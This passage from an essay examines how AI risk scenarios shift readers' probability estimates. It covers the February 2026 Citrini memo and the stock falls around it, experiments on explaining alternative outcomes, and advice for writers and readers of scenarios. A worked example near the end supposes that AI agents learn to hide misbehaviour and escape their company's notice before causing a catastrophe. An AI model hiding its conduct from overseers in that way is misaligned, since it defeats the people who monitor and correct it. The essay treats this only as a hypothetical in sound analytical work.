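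| Field | One passage in four | Other passages | Agreement with nine statements | Not significant |
| Existential Risk Observatory | No | Same people before | Concern (0 to 10) | +0.7 to +1.5 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | No | Same people before | Probability of extinction | +4 to +11 points |
| AI Impacts | No | Same people before | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | About +1.3 points |
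| Kestin and Soares | No | Same people before | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +6.4 points |
| *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* | Yes | No scenario | Probability of cooperation | +5 to +9 points |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the scale's four-point range. It can't be converted into a change in probability, because nobody knows what probability a person has in mind when choosing a 3 or a 4. The table's three figures for the probability of catastrophe also have a limitation, since they compare people's answers only with their own earlier answers. AI Impacts included a control text, but the 1.3-point rise is the change after the real arguments, not the difference between them and the control. Some of the change could come from people answering the same question twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

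Readers' initial views also shift with the news. When Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century, about 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12% did in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a text that alarmed readers in 2023 might now seem familiar to them.

The percentages people give may not match what they believe. Half of the participants in the AI Impacts polls gave at least an 11% chance that advanced AI would end or disempower humanity. A commenter doubted this figure, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If many of those answers were guesses, a story that moved them by a few points may have changed people's survey answers more than their expectations.

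## The Citrini memo and the stock market, February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini and Alap Shah published a retrospective story about AI. Its readers had money at stake. Share prices fell the next day, and some newspapers blamed the story.

### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the preface, the firm describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The narrator, a Citrini analyst, looks back to explain why.

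In the memo, AI tools become good enough at programming in late 2025 that companies can build their own versions of software they used to rent. They use this to bargain for lower prices, and the software firms respond by cutting staff and spending the savings on AI. Other employers of office workers do the same. One company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total spending falls. Shoppers' AI assistants compare every delivery app and avoid credit card fees, which ruins the business of middlemen such as DoorDash and hurts Mastercard. Laid-off workers spend less, so companies earn less and cut more jobs. In 2027, software companies default on their loans and the losses reach life insurers. By June 2028, the narrator wonders whether even people with excellent credit can keep paying their mortgages.

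The memo looks like everyday investment research. Unemployment "printed" 10.2%, companies are identified by their stock market codes ("DASH US"), and invented headlines in capitals are credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. In one headline, ServiceNow, a real software company, cuts 15% of its staff and its shares fall 18%. A friend of the firm loses a $180,000 job at Salesforce and ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. The memo has all four ingredients of a retrospective story and some hindsight bias, as when the narrator remarks that "it should have been clear all along". The closing lines return to February 2026, where Citrini says that some of these events certainly won't happen.

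### Monday's prices

On 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%, according to the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026). Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and Visa, which all appear in the memo, fell sharply, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* listed the falls given below for DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express. Some news reports gave smaller falls, of 4% to 6%.

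| Company | Change on 23 February | In the memo? | Other news about the company or industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | −7.2% | Yes | |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Yes | |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | Yes | |
| Blue Owl Capital | −3.4% | Yes | Continuing worry about its loans to software firms |
| IBM | −13.2% | No | Anthropic's announcement about COBOL |
| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | No | Anthropic's new security tool |
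| AppLovin | −9.1% | No | Continuing worry about AI competitors |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | No | Snow in the Northeast |

Choe did not mention the memo and attributed the day's losses to tariffs and to investors dumping companies that AI might undercut. On Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs and Trump had announced a new 10% tariff, which he raised to 15% on Saturday.

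IBM's fall, its largest in a day since October 2000, has a clearer explanation. Thomas (2026), in the Reuters report *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, linked it to a blog post that Anthropic published that Monday. Banks, insurers and governments still run programs written in COBOL, an old programming language, on IBM's computers. Anthropic wrote that its Claude Code tool could help them modernise these programs "in quarters instead of years". Fortune (2026) pointed out that IBM already sold AI tools for this work. So an ordinary company announcement, rather than a story set in the future, seems to have caused a fall nearly twice as large as American Express's.

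Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks. On 11 February, Chessum (2026) reported in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* that shares in many leading software companies had recently fallen by roughly 20% to 40%. On 17 February, Esposito (2026), in *Outpacing Change*, told clients of the trading firm Citadel Securities that the average software subscription company's shares had fallen 38% in a year, even though such companies' recurring revenue had grown by about 16%. The S&P 500 had also fallen further on 12 February than it did after the memo. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the index lost 1.6% that day as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt.

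The timing of Monday's fall doesn't settle whether the memo caused it. The memo had been online since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before AI fears took hold, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026). By lunchtime, people were already naming Citrini as the immediate cause. The *Financial Times* blog Alphaville mocked such claims by checking how shares had moved on the release days of famous dystopian fiction, as Slashdot's *Which Piece of Speculative Fiction Had the Greatest Single-Day Stock Market Impact?* recounts.

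### An event study of the wrong event

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price change came from a piece of news. For each company and day, they calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return),

where α and β describe how the share usually moves with a benchmark, such as a market index. What remains is the part of the change that the benchmark doesn't explain.

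*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of that week, but it was designed to test the effect of news about AI and COBOL, not the memo. It covers 31 companies around 24 February. From 23 to 25 February, eight firms that sell services for old software, including IBM, lost 6.4% more than the benchmark implied. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies lost 2.6% more. Without 23 February, the first group's loss relative to the benchmark shrinks to 0.9%, and the second group shows a gain of 0.3%. Nearly all of these losses therefore came on Monday the 23rd, when investors were reacting to both the Anthropic news and the Citrini memo.

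The sixteen financial companies include American Express and Capital One, both of which lose heavily in the memo, so Citrini's story may have caused some of the fall that the study links to COBOL. The benchmark averages seven software and internet companies, two of which, ServiceNow and Salesforce, are also in the memo. If the memo pulled down the benchmark, the study would understate the memo's effect on other companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with two other AI announcements, because unrelated news moved prices on the same days.

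### Fiction, argument or common knowledge

If the memo did cause part of the fall, investors may have treated fiction as evidence. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated news reports of a Martian invasion. Krugman thought the memo contained no new facts and had rattled investors who were already nervous about tariffs and a possible war with Iran. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) also dropped the label "scenario" and reads like a forecast that the S&P 500 will drop 38% by June 2028. If investors mistook a story for evidence, prices should recover once they notice, probably within days.

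Alternatively, the memo may have contained an argument that investors had not yet priced in. They had already marked down software companies, but fewer may have considered what happens to a card company when an AI assistant looks for the cheapest way to pay. The conclusion of such an argument can be new to investors even when every fact in it is public. If this explanation is right, the falls should last until somebody refutes the argument, and should extend to similar companies that Citrini didn't name.

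A lasting fall wouldn't require investors to find the story likely. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,910 before the memo. A 38% drop from 8,000, roughly its peak in the story, would take it to 4,960, which is 28% below that starting point. If investors expected no change in any other future, raising the probability of the crisis by 3.7 percentage points would lower the index's expected value by

0.037 × 28% ≈ 1.0%,

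which is all of Monday's fall, with nothing left over for tariffs. This is a rough calculation, since it ignores how much investors dislike risk.

The memo may instead have turned a private worry into common knowledge, meaning that investors knew about it, knew that others knew, and so on. According to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), technologists and economists had been having these discussions "beneath the surface". FXStreet's *The day Substack moved the S&P* (2026) attributed the market's reaction to attention, as the note had more than 20 million views but contained little new. An investor who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell DoorDash shares because they expect other readers to sell theirs. Citrini would presumably agree, as the firm believes that "narratives drive markets more than any other factor", according to Literary Hub's *This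 week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story*. If this explanation is right, prices should stay low as long as investors expect one another to worry, and a sober essay with as many readers should have had much the same effect.

The S&P 500 rebounded on Tuesday, which is equally consistent with a brief scare about the memo and one about tariffs. The more exposed companies didn't recover as quickly. In the event study's longest window, from 19 to 27 February, software service firms lost 7.6% and financial companies 4.8%, more than in the three-day window. That counts against a quick correction, although the longer window includes two days before the memo and the sample leaves out DoorDash, Uber and Mastercard. At least one fund, the Australian firm GCQ, bet on a recovery by buying about A$200 million of technology shares, according to GMT8 Press' *Hedge fund GCQ claims that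 the Citrini event marks the bottom* (2026). War broke out in the Middle East soon afterwards, so later prices provide very little evidence about the memo's effect.

### The rebuttals and the reply

Within days, Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg covered for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Flight noted that demand for software engineers was up 11% from a year earlier, and that a Federal Reserve survey analysis had found daily use of AI at work "unexpectedly stable", according to *A Substack post spooked Wall Street. That should worry all of us* (2026). Citadel also argued that replacing office workers at the pace Citrini described would take enormous computing power, as CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* explains. The hiring figures are good evidence that the crisis had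 not begun, but Citrini had not claimed that it had, since shares and profits in the memo are still rising in the autumn of 2026.

Krugman's more fundamental objection is that if AI makes an industry more productive, its prices fall and its customers have more left to spend elsewhere, so disrupting some businesses needn't reduce total spending. Krugman could see AI causing a recession only if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He thought there was no evidence of this. The memo's second half is about debt, including $2.5 trillion of private lending and $13 trillion of mortgages. The main disagreement is over whether incomes would fall far and fast enough for borrowers to default.

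The economist Anil Kashyap doubted the speed of change in the memo's scenario, because large organisations rarely change that quickly. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes this view and reports a poll of finance experts on whether an AI productivity boom in services, if it came within five years, would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61% of responses were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

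James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, gave the scenario a probability of 10% to 15% in a later interview, according to the summary *James van Geelen on his viral AI doom scenario*. He argued that the financial system had never been tested against such a transition. The memo did not include his probability estimate, which might have helped readers more than the word "scenario" did.

Traders on the prediction market Kalshi began with a similar figure, giving a "Citrini scenario" before July 2028 a chance of about one in ten, but by March they gave it more than 30%. The bet pays out if three of five things happen, including unemployment above 10%, a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 and a labour share of national income below 50%. None of the conditions requires AI to be the cause, so a war could raise the odds too. The odds also rose over several weeks, so the increase is hard to attribute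 to a first reading of the story.

### The memo's 2026 and the real one

Most of the memo's disasters happen in 2027 and 2028, but some of its earlier steps can already be compared with events.

- **Layoffs.** In the memo, AI layoffs begin in early 2026. US employers blamed AI for 27,645 job cuts in the first quarter, 12.7% of the total, according to *GAGI* (2026). But an August update from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites, found "no widespread displacement", though a gap in young workers' employment had widened to 19%.
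- **Growth.** The memo has fast growth in 2026, before inflation is taken out. The economy did grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter even after inflation, as Axios reported in November.
- **Productivity.** The narrator remembers output per hour rising at rates unseen since the 1950s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its recent range.
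- **Labour's share.** In the memo, workers' share of the economy falls to 46% by 2028. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, the *International Business Times* reported in December, which appears to meet one of Kalshi's conditions. The memo starts from 56% in 2024, so it must use a different measure.

The story has therefore been partly right about the direction of events but wrong about the productivity boom that was supposed to drive them. None of this tests the later steps, in which spending collapses and loans go bad.

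### What the price can't separate

Even if the memo caused every fall in the share prices of the companies it named, the retrospective frame may not have contributed. Citrini published the frame together with the argument, the company names and the invented headlines, and no comparison group read the argument as a plain forecast. Anthropic's COBOL post suggests that a text without that frame can move a share price a long way, but the post concerned a real product, so it isn't a fair comparison.

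A share price is also a poor measure of judged probability. It can fall because investors think a crisis is more likely, because they think it would do more damage, or because they expect others to sell. And it reflects the views of the people who traded that day, who may have been a small and unusually nervous fraction of the memo's readers.

Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* copied the memo's format and premise to describe the opposite outcome, a future in which abundant AI makes people better off. One reader felt more uneasy after reading the two back to back than after either one alone, because they are equally detailed and coherent but "completely contradict each other".

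## How to write and evaluate AI risk scenarios

The best-tested remedy for the explanation effect is to have people explain a second outcome after the first. Reading Citrini's memo together with its optimistic counterpart resembles this. Psychologists have tested the remedy in randomised experiments, but only with short exercises. Nobody appears to have tested most of the other advice for writers and readers of AI scenarios, so much of it is based on arithmetic or on results from other tasks.

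### Explaining another outcome

A sentence telling readers not to get carried away probably does little. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite possibility, either by instructing them to or by giving them materials that made it more obvious. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be fair did, both when they weighed new evidence on social issues and when they tested an impression of someone's personality.

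Hirt and Markman tested a similar remedy on numerical estimates. In their first experiment, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and how willing each was to take risks. The two cases showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better then estimated the correlation at 0.65, and those who explained why risk-takers might do worse estimated it at −0.17. Students who explained nothing estimated it at 0.32. Those who explained two different possibilities gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they explained.

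Another of their experiments comes closer to a retrospective story. Early in the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans read detailed reports on the seven teams in one division. Most then imagined that the season was over and the Montreal Expos had finished first, and wrote down evidence that might explain it. Some also did the same for a second team. Everyone then estimated the chance that the Expos would win the division.

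| Winners that people explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Expos | 68.6% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then a team they chose | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win, and explaining a Marlins victory barely helped. Hirt and Markman suggest that people who struggle to explain a far-fetched alternative may conclude that the first outcome is the likely one.

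Fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs victory then ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. They did not rank the Cardinals or Cubs much higher. Explaining how one believable rival could win seems to have reminded them that there were others.

The remedy removed only the increase that the first explanation had caused. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, even though they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If the Phillies were at least as likely to win, the other five teams would have no more than 8% between them, so 46% was probably too high from the start. The groups were also small, about 19 people each, and the fans wrote their own explanations, which few readers of a scenario will do.

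In an experiment with 548 students and a high school football game, Hirt and Markman found that explaining both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team also removed the bias. This is some reason to doubt that two stories about the same AI disaster must raise a reader's estimate of its probability more than one story does. But the students had to set aside their first explanation to write the second, whereas someone reading two similar novels can add one to the other.

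### When several stories help

For decades, planners have recommended using several scenarios. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that people who plan around a single scenario are more likely to get stuck on their first estimate of a risk. Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) notes that many organisations write several scenarios partly because they think it prevents overconfidence in any single forecast.

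Scenario planning spread much faster than evidence of its effects. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used it. When Phadnis and colleagues (2017) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgment, they found three, all with students. Two of them, one by Paul Schoemaker in 1993 and one by Kuhn and Sniezek, measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

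Confidence can also be a misleading measure. Suppose a manager expects to sell 90 to 110 machines next year, reads some scenarios and widens the range to 70 to 130. The wider range reflects more uncertainty, but the manager may feel surer of it after thinking harder. In the firefighter experiment, explaining a second possibility changed students' estimates but not their confidence in them.

Pairing a very bad future with a very good one may be a poor choice, because the good one may make the bad one look worse. In the experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people read a scenario and forecast what would follow. Those who had also seen a scenario with the opposite outlook made forecasts that were more extreme in the direction of the scenario they were forecasting from, and they were more confident. The participants did not judge how likely the scenario itself was.

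The most worrying results come from exercises in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

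The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The effect was strongest when "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who are usually the better forecasters, judged their own speciality. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, were protected by their tendency to scoff at odd scenarios. Tetlock thought the problem was that as the stories become more specific, so that Quebec secedes and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

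Tetlock's experts and the baseball fans both considered alternatives, but with opposite results. The fans explained one rival and then answered a single question about the Expos. The experts followed many branches in growing detail and gave each one a separate probability. Several stories therefore seem most likely to help when they have different, believable endings and the reader then judges one ending against all the others. They are more likely to inflate the judged probability of every branch when the reader becomes immersed in each story and rates it separately. Someone who reads about an AI takeover, an AI-designed plague and an AI-driven war, and gives a probability after each, is in much the same position as Tetlock's experts.

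One repair is to scale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. An expert whose probabilities totaled 158% could divide each by 1.58, which would lower a 60% estimate to 38%. This restores coherence, but it lowers every estimate by the same proportion, including any that the expert had judged correctly.

Asking people to consider every outcome from the start can make them more overconfident. In ten studies, Hu and Simmons (2019) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences, and asked some of them how likely every possible outcome was. The researchers expected this to reduce overconfidence, but it usually had the opposite effect, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed.

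Training has a better record. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which people were randomly assigned to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but also warned them about incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

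The researchers scored forecasts by squared error, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). For people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Across all groups, forecasts were most accurate with probability training, followed by scenario training and then no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later reported that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

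These are among the few results that show better forecasts, not just lower ones. But the tournament's questions stayed open for only about three months on average, and most had some history to learn from. An AI catastrophe has few precedents, so it is harder to start a forecast from how often similar events have happened.

### Advice for writers

A writer should say what a scenario is for, because otherwise readers will decide for themselves. In the comments under a post by the AI Futures Project, one reader took AI 2027 to mean that the world had a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that the team had always spread its probabilities over several years, with medians later than 2027. The reader answered that plenty of other people had also taken 2027 as a confident forecast, and suggested that the team show its current estimates on its front page.

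The scenario should also come with one probability for its specific path and another for the broader outcome. A note after the blackout history might read:

> This is one way a long blackout could happen in the next ten years. We give this route a 3% chance, and a long blackout from any cause a 26% chance. Our argument depends on the two suppliers and the loss of manual crews. We made up the Lisbon setting, the engineer and the dates.

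Readers can see from the 3% that the story is not a prediction, and from the 26% that an unlikely story can be about a fairly likely danger. Numbers may not completely undo the impression a story makes, but readers can check that impression against them.

The last two sentences of the note distinguish the details the argument depends on from those it doesn't. A writer can test a detail by changing it and asking whether the outcome becomes more or less likely. Replacing Lisbon with Porto changes nothing, but if there are twenty suppliers instead of two, a faulty update can no longer black out several countries. In an AI scenario, the argument usually depends on the assumption that AI systems greatly speed up AI research, and not on the president's name.

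Labels have not worked well, since many of Green and Brock's students forgot whether they had read fact or fiction. A note may work better after the story than before it, because readers are likely to form an estimate after they finish reading. An experimenter could easily test this by moving the note.

The most demanding habit is to write a second path, in similar detail, to a different outcome. The experiments suggest that this path should be believable and should differ on the point the reader is trying to judge. AI 2027 has two endings, but both follow from the same rapid progress, so readers get an alternative to extinction but not to the timeline. A reader judging the timeline would learn more from an equally detailed story in which progress stalls in 2027 because, for example, companies can't get enough electricity. The reader could also write a paragraph explaining how progress might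 stall, which would be closer to what the baseball fans did.

Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining plausible scenarios with probability judgments. The research organisation RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have turned a similar idea into a procedure, described by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners write scenarios, identify what drives them and list early signs that each scenario is coming true. They turn the signs into precise questions, ask a crowd of forecasters for probabilities, and revise the scenarios as the forecasts change. For the blackout history, one question might be whether a third supplier will win a contract with a large grid operator before 2029. The method is still a proposal, but it would show readers which parts of a story were becoming more likely and require writers to say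 in advance what would count as evidence against their story.

### Testing a policy with a story

A scenario can be useful even when nobody knows how probable it is. The AI Futures Project has challenged people to put their AI policy proposals through "scenario scrutiny", which means working out in concrete detail how events could unfold and whether the policy would still work.

Writing a story about a proposed treaty can reveal gaps that are easy to miss in a one-page summary. Suppose the United States and China agree to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems and to inspect each other's data centres, and a writer describes the first few months. One country is half a year ahead when the pause begins, and in the fourth month inspectors find a data centre that this country never declared. The writer has to decide who can order it to shut down, what happens if its owner refuses,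 and why the leading country signed, and may find that the treaty has no answers.

For this purpose, the undeclared data centre only has to be plausible. A treaty that would collapse in a future with a 2% chance of happening has a real weakness, and its drafters may be able to fix it easily.

One of the project's tests is whether a plan works only if a major country or company acts against its own incentives. A commenter objected that leaders such as President Trump often act on ego or whim, so the test could rule out things that will happen. A reply defended the test as a "sanity check" that counts irrational behaviour against a plan but still lets its author argue that the behaviour is likely. Another commenter wanted scenarios to specify who has the authority to pause, verify or enforce, since otherwise they are "fiction with incentives elided".

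A plausible story can reveal a flaw in a policy, but choosing between policies also requires probabilities. Suppose one treaty fails in a future with a 2% chance, and another fails in a different future with a 20% chance. If only the first failure becomes a gripping story, a committee might pick the second treaty, which is ten times as likely to fail. Working through the story may also lead people to judge its events more likely, as it did with Tetlock's experts.

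There is little evidence on whether such exercises lead to better policies. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) noted that little research had tested the effects of using scenarios and forecasts. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery using either scenarios or forecasts. Researchers could run a similar experiment with AI policies and count the real weaknesses each group found.

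### A check for readers

Readers can compare their own estimates before and after a story. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 4% chance by 2040, reads a story about one, and then gives it a 15% chance. The story has three main links, and the reader estimates each one given the links before it:

- A leading company hands its AI research over to AI agents: 50%.
- The agents learn to hide misbehaviour, and the company doesn't notice: 40%.
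- The agents cause a catastrophe: 30%.

The chance of the whole path is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

By the reader's own figures, the story's path accounts for 6 of the 15 percentage points. The other 9 must come from catastrophes that happen in other ways, and the reader should be able to name some, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus.

The reader should then ask why those other routes now seem so likely. Before the story, all routes together came to 4%, so the other routes accounted for at most 4 points. They now account for 9. A true fact that bears on several routes, such as evidence that companies' monitoring misses a great deal, could justify that increase. Without such a fact, the new total should be at most 4% + 6% = 10%, and less if the original 4% already included some of the story's path.

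The check can also show that an estimate is too low. A reader who accepts all three figures but puts the total chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind at 4% has inconsistent estimates, and has to raise the total to at least 6% or lower one of the figures.

But the check works only if the reader's estimates for the three links are reasonable, and it can't show whether they are. The reader has just finished a story in which all three happened, and the word-pair experiments showed that people can greatly overestimate how often one thing follows another when they see the two together. If each estimate is 10 percentage points too high, the path's real chance is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4%. If each is 10 points too low, perhaps because of the multiple-stage fallacy, it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%.

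Finding the other 9 points may also be too easy. Someone who looks for routes to a catastrophe will think of several, and listing them can make the catastrophe seem more probable without any new evidence. It would be safer to list some routes to a good outcome as well.

A reader can partly guard against biased estimates of a story's links by making those estimates before reading it, if a summary is available. Otherwise, the experiments on explaining alternatives suggest that it helps to pause at each link and work out a believable way it could have gone differently. In the example, the company might catch the agents hiding something and shut them down.

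It also helps to ask other people for their estimates. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a trial in which adjusting each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, and then combining the judgments of different analysts, cut the average error by 61%. A reader working alone can do only the first step. In the same trial, a structured technique for weighing competing hypotheses did not make analysts more accurate.

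### The case against caution

A careful scenario may reach fewer people. A story with two probabilities, a list of inventions and an equally detailed rival story takes longer to read than a thriller. A dry forecast may find hardly any readers, and so correct few people's estimates.

An exaggerated story can leave a reader closer to the truth. If the real chance of a disaster is 5%, a reader whose estimate rises from 1% to 8% is now wrong by 3 percentage points instead of 4. As with a premortem, the gain depends on people's initial estimates, which writers rarely know.

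Persuasion is also a different aim from forecasting. A campaigner for inspections at data centres can win support with a story that shows how much damage a disaster would do, or how cheap inspections are, without changing anyone's estimate of how likely the disaster is. Readers therefore have little reason to fault a story openly presented as a campaign for forecasting poorly, or to believe a forecast because it reached a large audience.

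A text that tries to do both runs into trouble. In the same discussion of scenario scrutiny, Kokotajlo said the AI Futures Project's first priority is to be correct, and its second is to explain its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. He described the result as a double bind, in which some people accuse the team of panicking and others say it would act more urgently if it believed its own forecasts. One commenter doubted that accuracy would be enough to win influence, recalling an investment broker who warned of the American housing bubble and was right, but soon lost his audience.

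Campaigners may overestimate how much vividness helps them, since the research on stories found no clear advantage over plain texts in changing beliefs. Most of the precautions would also take little effort, and a four-sentence note on the last page would leave the story before it just as gripping. Only the rival story would take much work, because a good scenario can take a team months to write.
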